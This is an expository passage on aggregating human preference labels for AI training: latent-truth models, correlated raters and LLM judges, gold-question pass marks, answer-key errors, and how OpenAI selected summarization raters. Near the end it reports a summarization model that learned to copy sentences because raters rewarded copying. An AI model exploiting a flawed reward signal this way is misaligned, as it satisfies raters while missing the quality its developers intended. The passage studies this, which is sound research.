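On two-option items, reversing every answer and changing each accuracy $p_j$ to $1-p_j$ gives a mirror-image solution with the same likelihood. In the ten comparisons that included the wedding message, EM gave David and Ewa an accuracy of 1 and the other three 0.6, with B as the better message. In the mirror image, David and Ewa are wrong every time, the other three are right on 40% of items, and A is the better message. More votes from the same five people wouldn't show which solution is correct, because each new vote would have the same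 probability under both.

Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, found the same symmetry in a model that lets a rater's accuracy vary from question to question. The number of equivalent solutions grows with more than two options and full confusion matrices. The labels for the anaesthetists' four grades can be arranged in 24 ways, all with the same likelihood.

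### Assumptions about how good the raters are

*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists three assumptions that researchers use to choose between the mirror images: every rater is right at least half the time, the raters' average accuracy is at least one half, or one particular rater is right at least half the time.

The least demanding assumption is that one particular rater, such as Ewa, is right more often than not. If a developer knows this about Ewa, only one of the two solutions is possible, and everyone else's accuracy follows from it. But the developer can't learn this from the votes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes a similar point about a more general model, in which it is enough to specify the direction of one informative annotator's answers.

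Shah and colleagues make a much stronger assumption, that every worker has at least an even chance of being right on every question. They defend it with evidence that crowdworkers at worst answer at random, and they limit their paper to objective tasks with a single correct answer. The assumption rules out any question on which most people favor the wrong option. For example, if 70% of raters prefer a chatbot's confident but false answer, their average accuracy on that item is 0.3, which violates the assumption. A weaker assumption, that raters do better than chance on average across all items, would allow such an item.

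A prior is a weaker form of the same assumption, since enough data can override it. The MACE simulations showed that a prior can make results worse when most raters are spammers. Hovy and colleagues suggest that priors chosen to reflect the pool of raters should work better, but a developer would need to know roughly how good the raters were to choose them. The simulations were also an easy test, because none of the spammers coordinated on wrong answers.

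### Raters who make the same mistakes

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters make errors independently, given the correct answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this assumption, called conditional independence, as the key one in the model. It is why agreement counts as evidence. Raters who work independently seldom make the same mistake on the same items, so if they keep giving the same answer, that answer is most likely correct.

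Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are each right on 70% of items, but they trained together and always give the same answer. David works alone and is right on 80%. The three choose A and David chooses B. A model that treats the votes as independent multiplies the odds for A by 0.7/0.3 three times and divides by 0.8/0.2 once, which gives odds of about 3.2 to 1 for A. But the three matching votes contain no more information than one, and counting them once gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 for B. Both calculations use the right accuracies. If the model also had to estimate the accuracies from the votes, it would rate the three as almost always right because they never disagree.

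Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three annotators in which ignoring the dependence between them leads to near certainty about the wrong label, even though the accuracies used for the annotators are again correct. They also prove that adding judges doesn't always solve the problem. In their construction, each judge is right more often than not, but on some items nearly all of them give the same wrong answer. A method that assumes independence treats this agreement as very strong evidence, and its error rate doesn't approach zero as more judges are added. A method that accounts for the correlations can get arbitrarily close to zero in the same setting, because how strongly the judges agree depends on which answer is correct.

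How strong such correlations are in practice is a question that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied with LLM judges. They ran five open-weight models with two kinds of prompt each, which made ten judges, on 1,133 pairs of answers from RewardBench. An error was a verdict that differed from the benchmark's label. The correlation $\bar\rho$ between two judges' errors averaged 0.206. A standard approximation converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

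$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

For ten judges the result is about 3.5. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on a subset of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The 1.4 figure describes how much the votes reduce statistical noise and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. Their majority vote was right on 93% of pairs, the best result of any group in that comparison.

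Overcounting votes can also change conclusions about which system is better. In one set of simulated comparisons, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair of answers as one observation.

Some of what Hossain and colleagues count as shared error may come from the benchmark. Given an accuracy of 92% and a correlation of 0.56, any two of the three strong judges must have both contradicted the label on about 5% of pairs. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the judges were right about those pairs, the figures would be much the same. The researchers tested for label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this test for the ten open-weight judges, which contradicted the label on more than a third of pairs, so a few wrong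 labels made little difference.

One remedy is to discount votes from raters who depend on each other. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) groups AI agents built on the same base model and scales down their votes until each group counts as about one vote. A developer usually knows which base model an agent runs on, but nobody has a comparable list of which human raters share a habit or a taste.

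### Ten raters with two outlooks

Raters can also give correlated answers because they want different things from a chatbot. Suppose six of ten raters hold one outlook and the other four hold another. The two outlooks imply different answers on 30% of two-option items and the same answer on the rest. Every rater is equally careful and gives her own outlook's answer 90% of the time.

Take the majority outlook as the truth. The six raters who hold it have an accuracy of 0.9. The other four match it 90% of the time where the outlooks agree and 10% of the time where they differ, so their accuracy is

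$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

The log-odds weights of a Dawid–Skene model then give a vote from one of the six a weight of 2.20 and a vote from one of the four a weight of 0.66. If someone with the minority outlook provides the gold labels instead, the two groups' accuracies and weights are swapped.

| | Majority outlook as truth | Minority outlook as truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each of the six | 0.90 | 0.66 |
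| Accuracy of each of the four | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| The four raters' share of the total weight | 17% | 69% |
| Odds if all ten vote with their outlook on a contested item | 37,000 to 1 for the majority's answer | 123 to 1 for the minority's answer |

In an unweighted vote, the four raters would have 40% of the votes. The model turns this six-to-four split into near certainty for either side, depending on the standard of correctness.

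Without gold labels, EM starts from the majority vote and produces accuracy estimates close to those in the first column. With the resulting weights, the six raters decide a contested item whenever at least four of them vote for their outlook's answer, which happens 98% of the time. The next round therefore scores the raters against nearly the same answers and gives them nearly the same accuracies.

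The better-than-chance assumption can't decide between the two standards, because all ten raters are right more than half the time under either one. Their average accuracy is 0.80 under one and 0.76 under the other. The assumption rules out only the mirror images, in which everyone is usually wrong. The larger group of raters doesn't always win either. In the ten comparisons with the wedding message, David and Ewa prevailed over three raters because they agreed with each other every time, while the three sometimes disagreed.

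Which raters have correlated errors also depends on the standard. If the majority outlook is the truth, two of the four minority raters are both wrong on 25% of items, about twice as often as expected by chance. The correlation between their errors is 0.60, slightly higher than for the three strong LLM judges, while the errors of the six majority raters are uncorrelated. If the minority outlook is the truth, the results are reversed. A developer who measures correlated errors against a set of labels therefore can't tell from the correlation whether the raters share a blind spot or just disagree with whoever wrote the labels.

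If the developer counts each correlated group as one vote and treats each outlook as a group, contested items end in a one-to-one tie. Counting a group as one vote may be sensible for software agents that repeat the same mistake, but it is harder to justify for six people who want the same thing.

### The objection from medical testing

Medical researchers use the same kind of model to estimate how accurate diagnostic tests are when no perfect test exists. They call the hidden categories latent classes. Paun and colleagues cite a 2004 paper on this use, Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*.

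Suppose two of three tests for an infection detect antibodies, which remain in the blood after recovery, while the third detects the virus itself. The antibody tests agree on nearly every patient, including those who have recovered. A latent-truth model will therefore estimate who has antibodies. It will classify recovered patients as infected and count the virus test's correct negative results as errors. The model's fit to the data doesn't reveal this problem, because the three test results really are independent once a patient's antibody status is known. The model's main assumption, independence, holds for antibodies but not for the infection that the doctors wanted to detect.

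Defenders of these models can reply that the models work well when an independent fact drives the answers. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, mention mammograms, where a biopsy can confirm whether a lesion is malignant. Simulations in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) also support the reply. They used twelve raters, two of them adversarial, to sort products with known categories. With five labels per product, Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4% of the categories and majority vote 87.3%. When mediocre raters replaced the two adversaries, Dawid–Skene's lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points, so about half of its advantage came from handling raters who were usually wrong.

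The reply is convincing for tasks like these, and the textual entailment and word sense tasks behind MACE were similar. But the infection in the example was also a fact, and the model still estimated something else. The model estimates the fact only when it is the main thing the raters' answers have in common. Raters who compare two proofs may agree because one is valid, but raters who compare two wedding messages may agree because they like short ones, and the model would then estimate which message is shorter.

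### A group's answer key

Cultural consensus theory uses a very similar model but treats the resulting answers only as correct for the group being studied. Romney and colleagues developed it for researchers who ask members of a group about shared knowledge without knowing the answers themselves. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the problem to working out the answer key to a test while grading the test takers. A person's competence measures how well she knows the group's answers. As *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains, the method gives more weight to competent members and assumes that the consensus answer is correct.

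The theory also offers a check on whether there is only one key. Suppose each person either knows the group's answer, with probability $D$, or guesses evenly between two options. The chance-corrected agreement between two people, which here is twice their raw agreement minus 1, is then the product of their competences:

$$2\,P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) - 1 = D_i D_j$$

If everyone uses the same answer key, one number per person explains the whole table of agreements. The table then has one large eigenvalue, and the rest are small. Researchers commonly accept that a group has a single culture if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second.

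The ten raters fail this test, which is the correct result. A rater who gives the answer that fits her outlook 90% of the time has a competence of 0.8 in her own group, so the corrected agreement is 0.64 for two raters with the same outlook and 0.26 for two with different outlooks. If each diagonal entry is also 0.64, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues is 2.6, which is below 3.

The test can still miss smaller differences and more uneven splits. If the outlooks differed on 20% of items instead of 30%, the ratio would be 4.3. If they differed on 30% but the raters split eight to two, it would be 5.3. Both cases would count as a single culture, and the model would give the minority lower competence scores. The test is most useful when the groups are similar in size, but then an ordinary vote count would already show many close splits.

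In a recent application, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had language models answer 310 scenarios as four personas for each of 20 countries. All 20 panels passed. For one of the models tested, the median ratio was 23.3, but in one country the personas were not unanimous on 24% of the scenarios. Personas can therefore disagree fairly often even when the ratio is high.

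Later versions of the theory allow several answer keys and estimate which people share each one. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on one such version to study opinions about AI. For the ten raters, a model with two keys could give each rater an accuracy of 0.9 against her own group's key, so nobody would look unreliable. But the developer would have two labels for 30% of the items and would still have to decide which one to train on, or whether to use both.

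### A few trusted labels

A developer can also choose between groups of raters by labeling some items herself. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, showed that this can work even if reliable raters are a minority and the others collude. In their model, a manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, say the top 10%. At least a share $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent of one another. The other raters may do anything, including copying the reliable raters' habits.

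Reliable raters must roughly agree about which items are best, so they form a cluster that contains at least a share $\alpha$ of all raters. There can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of that size. The manager rates a random sample of items and picks the cluster that agrees with her. Most pairs of raters rated no items in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it finds a simple pattern in the whole table of ratings and uses it to estimate each rater's top items.

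The manager's ratings are necessary when $\alpha$, the fraction of raters who are reliable, is below one half. Dishonest raters could then give the same ratings as the reliable raters, but with the items shuffled. Both groups would be equally consistent, and only an outside judgment could show which group's ratings fit the actual items.

With at least 99% probability, the selected items are on average at most $\epsilon$ worse than the true best ones, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The number of ratings needed from each person doesn't grow with the size of the collection. It can still be enormous. According to the theorem, it is enough for each rater to supply a number of ratings proportional to

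$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of items to select. If 40% of raters are reliable, the manager wants the top 10%, and she accepts an error of 0.1, this expression comes to about 1.6 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the bound is probably not the best possible. Their result shows that a minority of reliable raters can be enough in principle, but it is no guide to how many ratings to buy.

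"True" quality in this theorem means the manager's own ratings, apart from random noise. The reliable raters' scores don't have to match hers exactly, since some raters may be harsher than others, but the proof assumes that when she finds one item much better than another, they tend to as well. If they don't, according to the paper, "it is not clear that they should even be called reliable".

In a second paper, *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant generalized the idea to datasets in which only a share $\alpha$ of the points come from the source of interest and the rest are arbitrary. When $\alpha$ is one half or less, no method can be sure of finding the right answer, because the bad data may be an exact copy of the good data shifted to another place. An algorithm can still produce a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the right answer,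 which is called list-decodable learning. A small set of verified points is then enough to choose one from the list, since the number needed for $m$ candidates grows only with $\log m$.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that when estimating the center of a bell-shaped cloud of points, allowing a longer list of candidates can make the best one as accurate as desired. The length of the list doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in the data. Their guarantee assumes that the trusted points come from the same source as the good data. For preference labels, the person who supplies the trusted labels must therefore share the outlook that the developer wants to recover.

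In the ten-rater example, two candidates remain, one for each outlook. If the manager labels items without error, a single contested item is enough to choose between them, and ten items picked at random have a 97% chance of including at least one. Ten labels from a manager who holds the minority outlook would therefore usually make that outlook the standard for the whole dataset.

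## Gold questions and pass marks

Labeling companies use trusted labels in a simpler way, as the answer key to the gold questions that test raters. Each rater's score depends only on how well their answers match the key. This avoids the circularity of the latent-truth models, and ten raters who share a mistake can't override the key. However, errors in the key make the scores less accurate.

### How the test works

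CrowdFlower, a company that ran labeling tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, built an early version of a gold-question system. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) tested it on product searches from a large online retailer. Workers saw a query and a product and chose one of four labels: matching, not matching, off topic or spam. The retailer's experts had already labeled the products, and their labels served as the answer key.

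Workers first had to pass a test of 20 gold questions and earned nothing if they failed. After that, CrowdFlower added five gold questions for every 20 ordinary items. When a worker answered a gold question wrong, CrowdFlower showed the correct answer with an explanation. Workers whose accuracy on gold questions fell too low received a warning to reread the instructions, and CrowdFlower blocked those who still did badly. Of the 255 workers who opened the task, 149 took the entry test and 116 passed.

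Each product needed five judgments from trusted workers, so a blocked worker's answers didn't count toward the five. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) likewise recommends redoing a removed rater's work, and still paying the rater unless there is compelling evidence of fraud. The new answers come from people who passed the test, so if the test screens for taste as well as attention, votes for A will probably replace David's and Ewa's votes on the wedding message.

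Experts often write the answer key, but it can also come from workers' answers. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a 2012 patent application, describes choosing gold questions from ordinary items according to how workers answered them and how accurate those workers were. The system later drops gold questions that prove too subjective. Because this key records what accurate workers agree on, the test compares a rater with other raters.

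Workers also learn from gold questions with feedback. Le and colleagues gave five groups of workers different mixes of gold questions. The right answer was "not matching" for 8% of the gold questions in one group and 84% in another, but for 82.7% of the final test items in every group. As the share of "not matching" gold questions rose, workers correctly labeled more of the non-matching products, from 70% to 83%. Their average accuracy rose from 69% to 79%, still below the 82.7% that someone could get by answering "not matching" every time.

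Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group whose gold questions were split almost evenly between matching and not matching. They were 85% accurate in the group whose gold questions most resembled the test items. Only 17 to 37 workers passed in each group, so that difference may reflect who happened to join. The effect on individual workers is more convincing because it runs in the same direction across all five groups. It may have two causes, since the gold questions both taught workers and decided who could continue. If the longer answer usually wins in the answer key for preference data, a developer could end up with raters who favor long answers.

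Some developers show workers the gold answers, purely as training. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports that a refined version of this approach made the boxes workers drew around objects in images 7% more accurate than the baseline.

### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose a developer gives each candidate $n$ gold questions and admits those who match the key on at least $m$. If a candidate matches the key on a share $p$ of such questions in the long run, and her errors are independent, her chance of passing is

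$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With 40 questions and a pass mark of 75%, she needs 30 correct answers. A candidate whose true agreement with the key is 80% passes 84% of the time, and one at 70% passes 31% of the time. If half the applicants are of each kind, the raters who get in are 73% the first kind and 27% the second. Longer tests at the same mark separate them better:

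| Questions | Needed to pass | Candidate at 80% passes | Candidate at 70% passes | Share of admitted raters who are at 80% | Someone tossing a coin passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 6 | 80% | 55% | 59% | 14% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% | 42% | 66% | 2% |
| 40 | 30 | 84% | 31% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 75 | 91% | 16% | 85% | under 0.1% |
| 200 | 150 | 97% | 7% | 93% | under 0.1% |

The last column assumes two options per question. Twenty questions are enough to keep out nearly everyone who answers at random. Telling a fairly good rater from a slightly better one takes a hundred or more, which is a lot of work to ask of an applicant who may not be hired.

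The developer can also get a purer pool by raising the pass mark. If candidates must answer 34 of 40 gold questions correctly, 92% of the admitted raters have a long-run accuracy of 80% on such questions. But the test then rejects 71% of the candidates with that accuracy. To end up with 100 raters, the developer has to test about 650 applicants, compared with about 175 at the lower mark.

Repeated testing can also remove good raters. Suppose a platform scores each new block of 40 gold questions separately and removes anyone who falls below 75% on a block. A rater who answers 80% of gold questions correctly has only a 42% chance of passing all five blocks. If the platform instead scored all 200 answers together, she would have a 97% chance of passing. But scoring everything at the end means keeping bad raters for longer, so a platform that wants to act early has to accept some wrongful removals.

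### How many gold questions are enough

A rater who is answering a gold question isn't labeling anything new. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated the best trade-off for tasks in which people estimate a number, such as a price. In their simplest model, each estimate is the true value plus the rater's personal bias plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The developer works out each rater's bias from $k$ gold questions, subtracts it from her other answers, and averages the corrected answers of the $r$ raters who saw each item. The expected squared error is

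$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

More gold questions make the bias estimate more precise, which shrinks the term $1/k$. But if each rater can answer only $\ell$ items, every extra gold question replaces an ordinary one, so $r$ falls. The error is lowest when $k$ is about $\sqrt{\ell}$. For a rater who answers 100 items, the exact formula gives nine gold questions. It gives 12 if raters differ in how noisy they are rather than in bias, and 15 if they differ in both.

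A developer can use fewer gold questions by also scoring raters on how well they agree with one another on the ordinary items, much as MACE does with its control items. With 400 raters, 400 ordinary items and 100 answers per rater, the best number of gold questions falls to five. This combined method only works if its model of how raters answer is right. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased raters and fitted a model that ignored bias, the method needed almost half of all the questions to be gold, and it still did worse than scoring raters on gold questions alone.

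They also tested the theory on real estimates. For predictions of American football scores, the theory predicted close to the best number of gold questions. For the prices of 80 household items, which 155 students estimated, the best number tended to be higher than predicted. The price data also show why gold questions are useful. Every student tended to guess too low, and a few known prices revealed this, which comparing the students with one another could not have done.

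The square-root rule is a poor guide to pass marks, however. Liu and colleagues use gold questions to correct raters, and errors in those corrections partly cancel out when many raters judge the same item, but a mistaken decision to remove a rater is not offset in this way. If a developer used the nine gold questions as a test and required seven right answers, candidates who answer 80% of such questions correctly would pass 74% of the time, and those who answer 70% correctly would pass 46% of the time.

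In the main simulation in *Cheaper and Better* (2015), 31 workers each answered ten gold questions, and an algorithm chose whom to hire for 1,000 two-option items, penalizing workers whose reliability was uncertain. It hired fewer than ten, and their weighted vote was more accurate than that of a larger group that used the whole budget. Using more gold questions improved the results further. But the average simulated worker was right only about 53% of the time, so most of those left out would have added little. Among mostly competent raters, excluding people based on ten questions would lose more useful judgments.

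### Clear-cut and contested questions

This arithmetic treats $p$ as fixed for each rater, but $p$ also depends on which questions the developer puts in the test. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, arrange labeling tasks on a scale. At one end are facts that anyone can observe, such as how many times a name occurs in a document, where a different answer is probably a mistake. At the other end are judgments that draw on people's own beliefs and experience, where Kraus and Kroll want researchers to keep the disagreement.

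Items within one task can differ in the same way. Kraus and Kroll imagine raters who separate factual statements from opinionated religious speech. They expect nearly everyone to call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual, but they expect raters to disagree, depending on where they come from and who they are, over a sentence that pities some men and ends with "Bless them!" As a gold question, the Easter sentence would catch raters who aren't reading, while the "Bless them!" sentence would remove raters partly because of their background.

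Suppose the person who wrote the answer key for messages like the wedding reply prefers short ones, as Ana does, while Ewa prefers warm ones. Both women read carefully and match the key on 95% of clear-cut questions. On contested questions, Ana matches it 80% of the time and Ewa 20%. The test has 40 questions and a pass mark of 30.

| Clear-cut questions | Contested questions | Ana passes | Ewa passes | Someone tossing a coin passes |
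| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0 | almost always | almost always | 0.1% |
| 30 | 10 | almost always | 73% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 20 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When half of the questions are contested, Ewa fails the test as reliably as someone who isn't reading. The clear-cut questions already catch raters who answer at random, so a developer who only wants to exclude careless raters can leave out the contested ones. A developer may want to include them to find raters who will apply a particular house style, but should then describe a failed test as a mismatch in style.

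More detailed rules don't necessarily solve the problem. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television shows by violence and pursued high agreement so single-mindedly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A rater could have passed a test on those rules with answers that few viewers would accept.

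Klie and colleagues partly defend testing on subjective tasks. They argue that even when an item has no single true label, it is often easy to see that a particular label is wrong. For the wedding message, a gold question could pair a decent reply with one that accepts the invitation, and Ana and Ewa would both get it right. But such questions can't establish which of two decent replies is better, and those comparisons make up much of the work.

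### Errors in the answer key

Keys can also contain plain mistakes. Klie and colleagues collect published estimates of the share of wrong labels in well-known datasets, including 5.8% for ImageNet (labeled photographs), 6.1% for part of CoNLL-2003 (news text with names marked), and up to 30% for GoEmotions (texts labeled by emotion). Among the dataset papers they surveyed that reported an error rate, the average was 8.27% and the median 6.00%. These figures are for whole datasets. A separate set of gold questions may have fewer errors, especially if experts wrote it, but the figures suggest that nobody should assume a key is perfect.

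Suppose 8% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong, for reasons unrelated to the raters. A rater who is right 80% of the time then matches the key on only 75% of questions, because she is marked wrong on most of the questions where the key is wrong. Her chance of passing the 40-question test drops from 84% to about 60%. Better raters still score higher, so the developer may notice only that too few people pass.

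An error rate also measures agreement, in this case with whoever checked the labels. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from the dataset, which covers relations between people, companies and other entities in text, and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Later researchers checked the whole dataset and found 23.9%. The two teams must have judged some of the same kinds of labels differently. Klie and colleagues present the gap as a warning about small samples, but if the 300 items were a random sample, the margin of error was only about three percentage points, far too small to explain it.

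### Testing and removal in practice

Academic datasets seldom report tests of this kind. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, a little over half of which involved human annotation or validation. Of the papers with human work, 9% mentioned control questions, 18% a qualification test and 13% removing raters. A larger share, 26%, filtered workers by measures such as the share of their past tasks that other clients had accepted. Klie and colleagues cite earlier research that found no clear relation between those filters and work quality. The counts cover only what papers reported, so actual use may be higher.

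Most of the evidence about commercial preference data comes from companies' descriptions of themselves. In *Inside the data factory* (2024), Labelbox says it scores raters by the share of their answers that match benchmark answers. Preference comparisons usually have no benchmark answers, so Labelbox creates them by having raters choose a winner by consensus and highly trusted people verify the choice. In one of its review processes, two raters work independently and an expert decides wherever they differ. The company also gives each rater a trust score that combines past accuracy, consistency, completion rate and the ability to handle complex assignments. Raters with high scores may get more critical tasks, and those with low scores may get more training or closer oversight. Labelbox says it accepts 3% of applicants.

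On questions without a clear right answer, Labelbox writes that "the model creator is the ultimate judge". This is reasonable for a contractor, since the client wrote the instructions and is paying for data that fits them, and Labelbox charges only for data that meets an agreed standard. But a rater with 90% accuracy on such questions agrees with the client 90% of the time, and the score doesn't measure whether users would agree with either of them. Labelbox does allow for mistakes in the key. When raters agree with one another but not with the benchmark answers, it advises refining the benchmark, bringing in experts to look for systematic bias and adjusting the training materials.

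Candidates may have to take these tests without pay. Toloka's guide to setting up search relevance tasks has workers complete a training pool and then an exam. It suggests that, to save money, a client might pay nothing for a short but complicated exam that few people will pass. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers problems including unpaid training time, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work.

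Press reports suggest that careful people also fail because they get too little guidance and time. In interviews with the *Guardian* that SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarizes, raters complained of vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training and unrealistic time limits. The SlashGear writer, who had done similar work for several companies, also found the time too short. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, accepted a position as a "writing analyst" in 2024 and only then discovered that she would be rating AI output for Google, according to a *Guardian* report reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). Le and colleagues had already warned that honest workers who misunderstand a task also produce errors, but their test at least gave those workers an explanation and a chance to improve.

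Platforms also remove raters for reasons unrelated to an answer key. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports on an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and saw internal guidelines. Two of the contractors said that people had lost their places for using AI to do the rating. Under the guidelines, reviewers should rely on their own judgment of patterns such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work, avoid detection software because it is unreliable, and not tell contractors what raised suspicion. Withholding that information makes cheating harder to hide, but a contractor who is falsely accused also has more trouble responding. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors, said that it removes experts as soon as it confirms they used AI.

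Another rater, who had worked for several companies, told 404 Media that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Someone who did either on a 40-question entry test would almost certainly fail, but the test works only if raters behave the same way afterwards. Gold questions mixed into daily work are meant to catch people who stop trying after they pass. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* points out that workers can sometimes recognize these questions, particularly when a platform keeps reusing a small set.

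## Selecting raters by agreement with researchers

Researchers can also treat their own labels as correct and measure each rater's researcher agreement, which is the share of items on which the rater gives the same answer as they do. OpenAI and Meta have both used this measure to choose raters, while Anthropic decided against doing so in a comparable project in 2022.

### The summarization projects

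*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on human judgments of its output. The tasks included continuing a story in a happy tone and summarizing Reddit posts and news articles. OpenAI hired Scale AI to find the raters and explained the work through written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged.

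Scale first taught the task to a few trusted raters. It then used items on which several of them agreed as gold questions for a larger group of freelancers, and removed freelancers who scored badly. These scores measured how well a freelancer matched the trusted raters. They reflected the researchers' views only as far as the trusted raters had learned them, although Scale sometimes also checked the work against a few labels from the researchers.

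Raters picked the best of four outputs, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. On the happy continuations, two researchers chose the same output 62% of the time, a researcher and a rater 44%, and two raters 38%. On the Reddit summaries, the figures were 61%, 38% and 46%, so raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers. One would expect this if the raters shared a standard that the researchers didn't, but the estimates come from 100 items, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

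The trained model learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, because that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

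The raters' choices were defensible, because their instructions told them to penalize invented information but didn't mention copying or ask for fresh wording. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found the copying model accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed how OpenAI worked with its raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They defined the task as producing summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The researchers first compared many summaries on their own, discussed disagreements with a small group of raters, and then wrote instructions for a larger group.

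New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and dismissed the lowest-performing raters as the project went on. They answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements by video call. Raters earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, so they had less reason to look for shortcuts.

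The training mattered because the written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but gave no fixed rule for trading one off against another. Raters were to learn to make these trade-offs "through practice and feedback on our website". So a rater who disagreed with the researchers about a trade-off hadn't necessarily broken a rule, and might just not have learned their preferences yet.

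The new team also found some support for the earlier raters' judgments. In 2019, raters had preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary for 89% of news articles, which Ziegler and colleagues took as more evidence of the mismatch. Stiennon and colleagues found the same preference among their own raters, checked the summaries by hand, and generally agreed with the raters. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly with the new raters, so the earlier concern may have been justified there.

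### How closely raters can match researchers

On one set of comparisons, raters in the 2020 project agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. Across all the training data, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

These figures limit how high a rater can score. Suppose the researchers share an underlying standard, and each gives the answer that fits it 84% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that two of them agree is then

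$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

which is the observed figure. A rater who knew the shared standard perfectly would still match any one researcher only 84% of the time. To match a researcher 77% of the time, she would have to follow the standard on about 90% of comparisons, more often than the researchers do.

The result depends on how the researchers write the key. When they discussed comparisons with one another, they agreed about 95% of the time. A key the researchers settle together is therefore likely to contain fewer personal quirks than one researcher's first impressions, and raters who understand the shared standard should score higher on it. But the discussion may also have persuaded some researchers to drop views that others would share, so the higher agreement doesn't prove the final answers are better.

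A rater's agreement with researchers also depends on how hard the comparisons are. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest. Raters who receive harder comparisons will look less reliable unless the researchers adjust for difficulty.

Stiennon and colleagues also used their own labels after hiring. They worked out how confident each rater had to be in a choice before they could expect to agree with it 80% of the time. They then chose among reward models using only comparisons where the rater's confidence was above that threshold. The researchers' judgment influenced both which raters stayed and which reward model the project used.

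They found that leaving out raters with lower agreement "did not help" the reward model, and that removing comparisons raters were less sure about made it less accurate. This is evidence against discarding more data from a team that researchers have already trained and monitored. It doesn't show what would have happened without the entry threshold, because the researchers had already turned away or dismissed the weakest raters.

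### Screening for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed raters who could judge a much wider range of requests, some of them sensitive. They assessed candidates in four ways:

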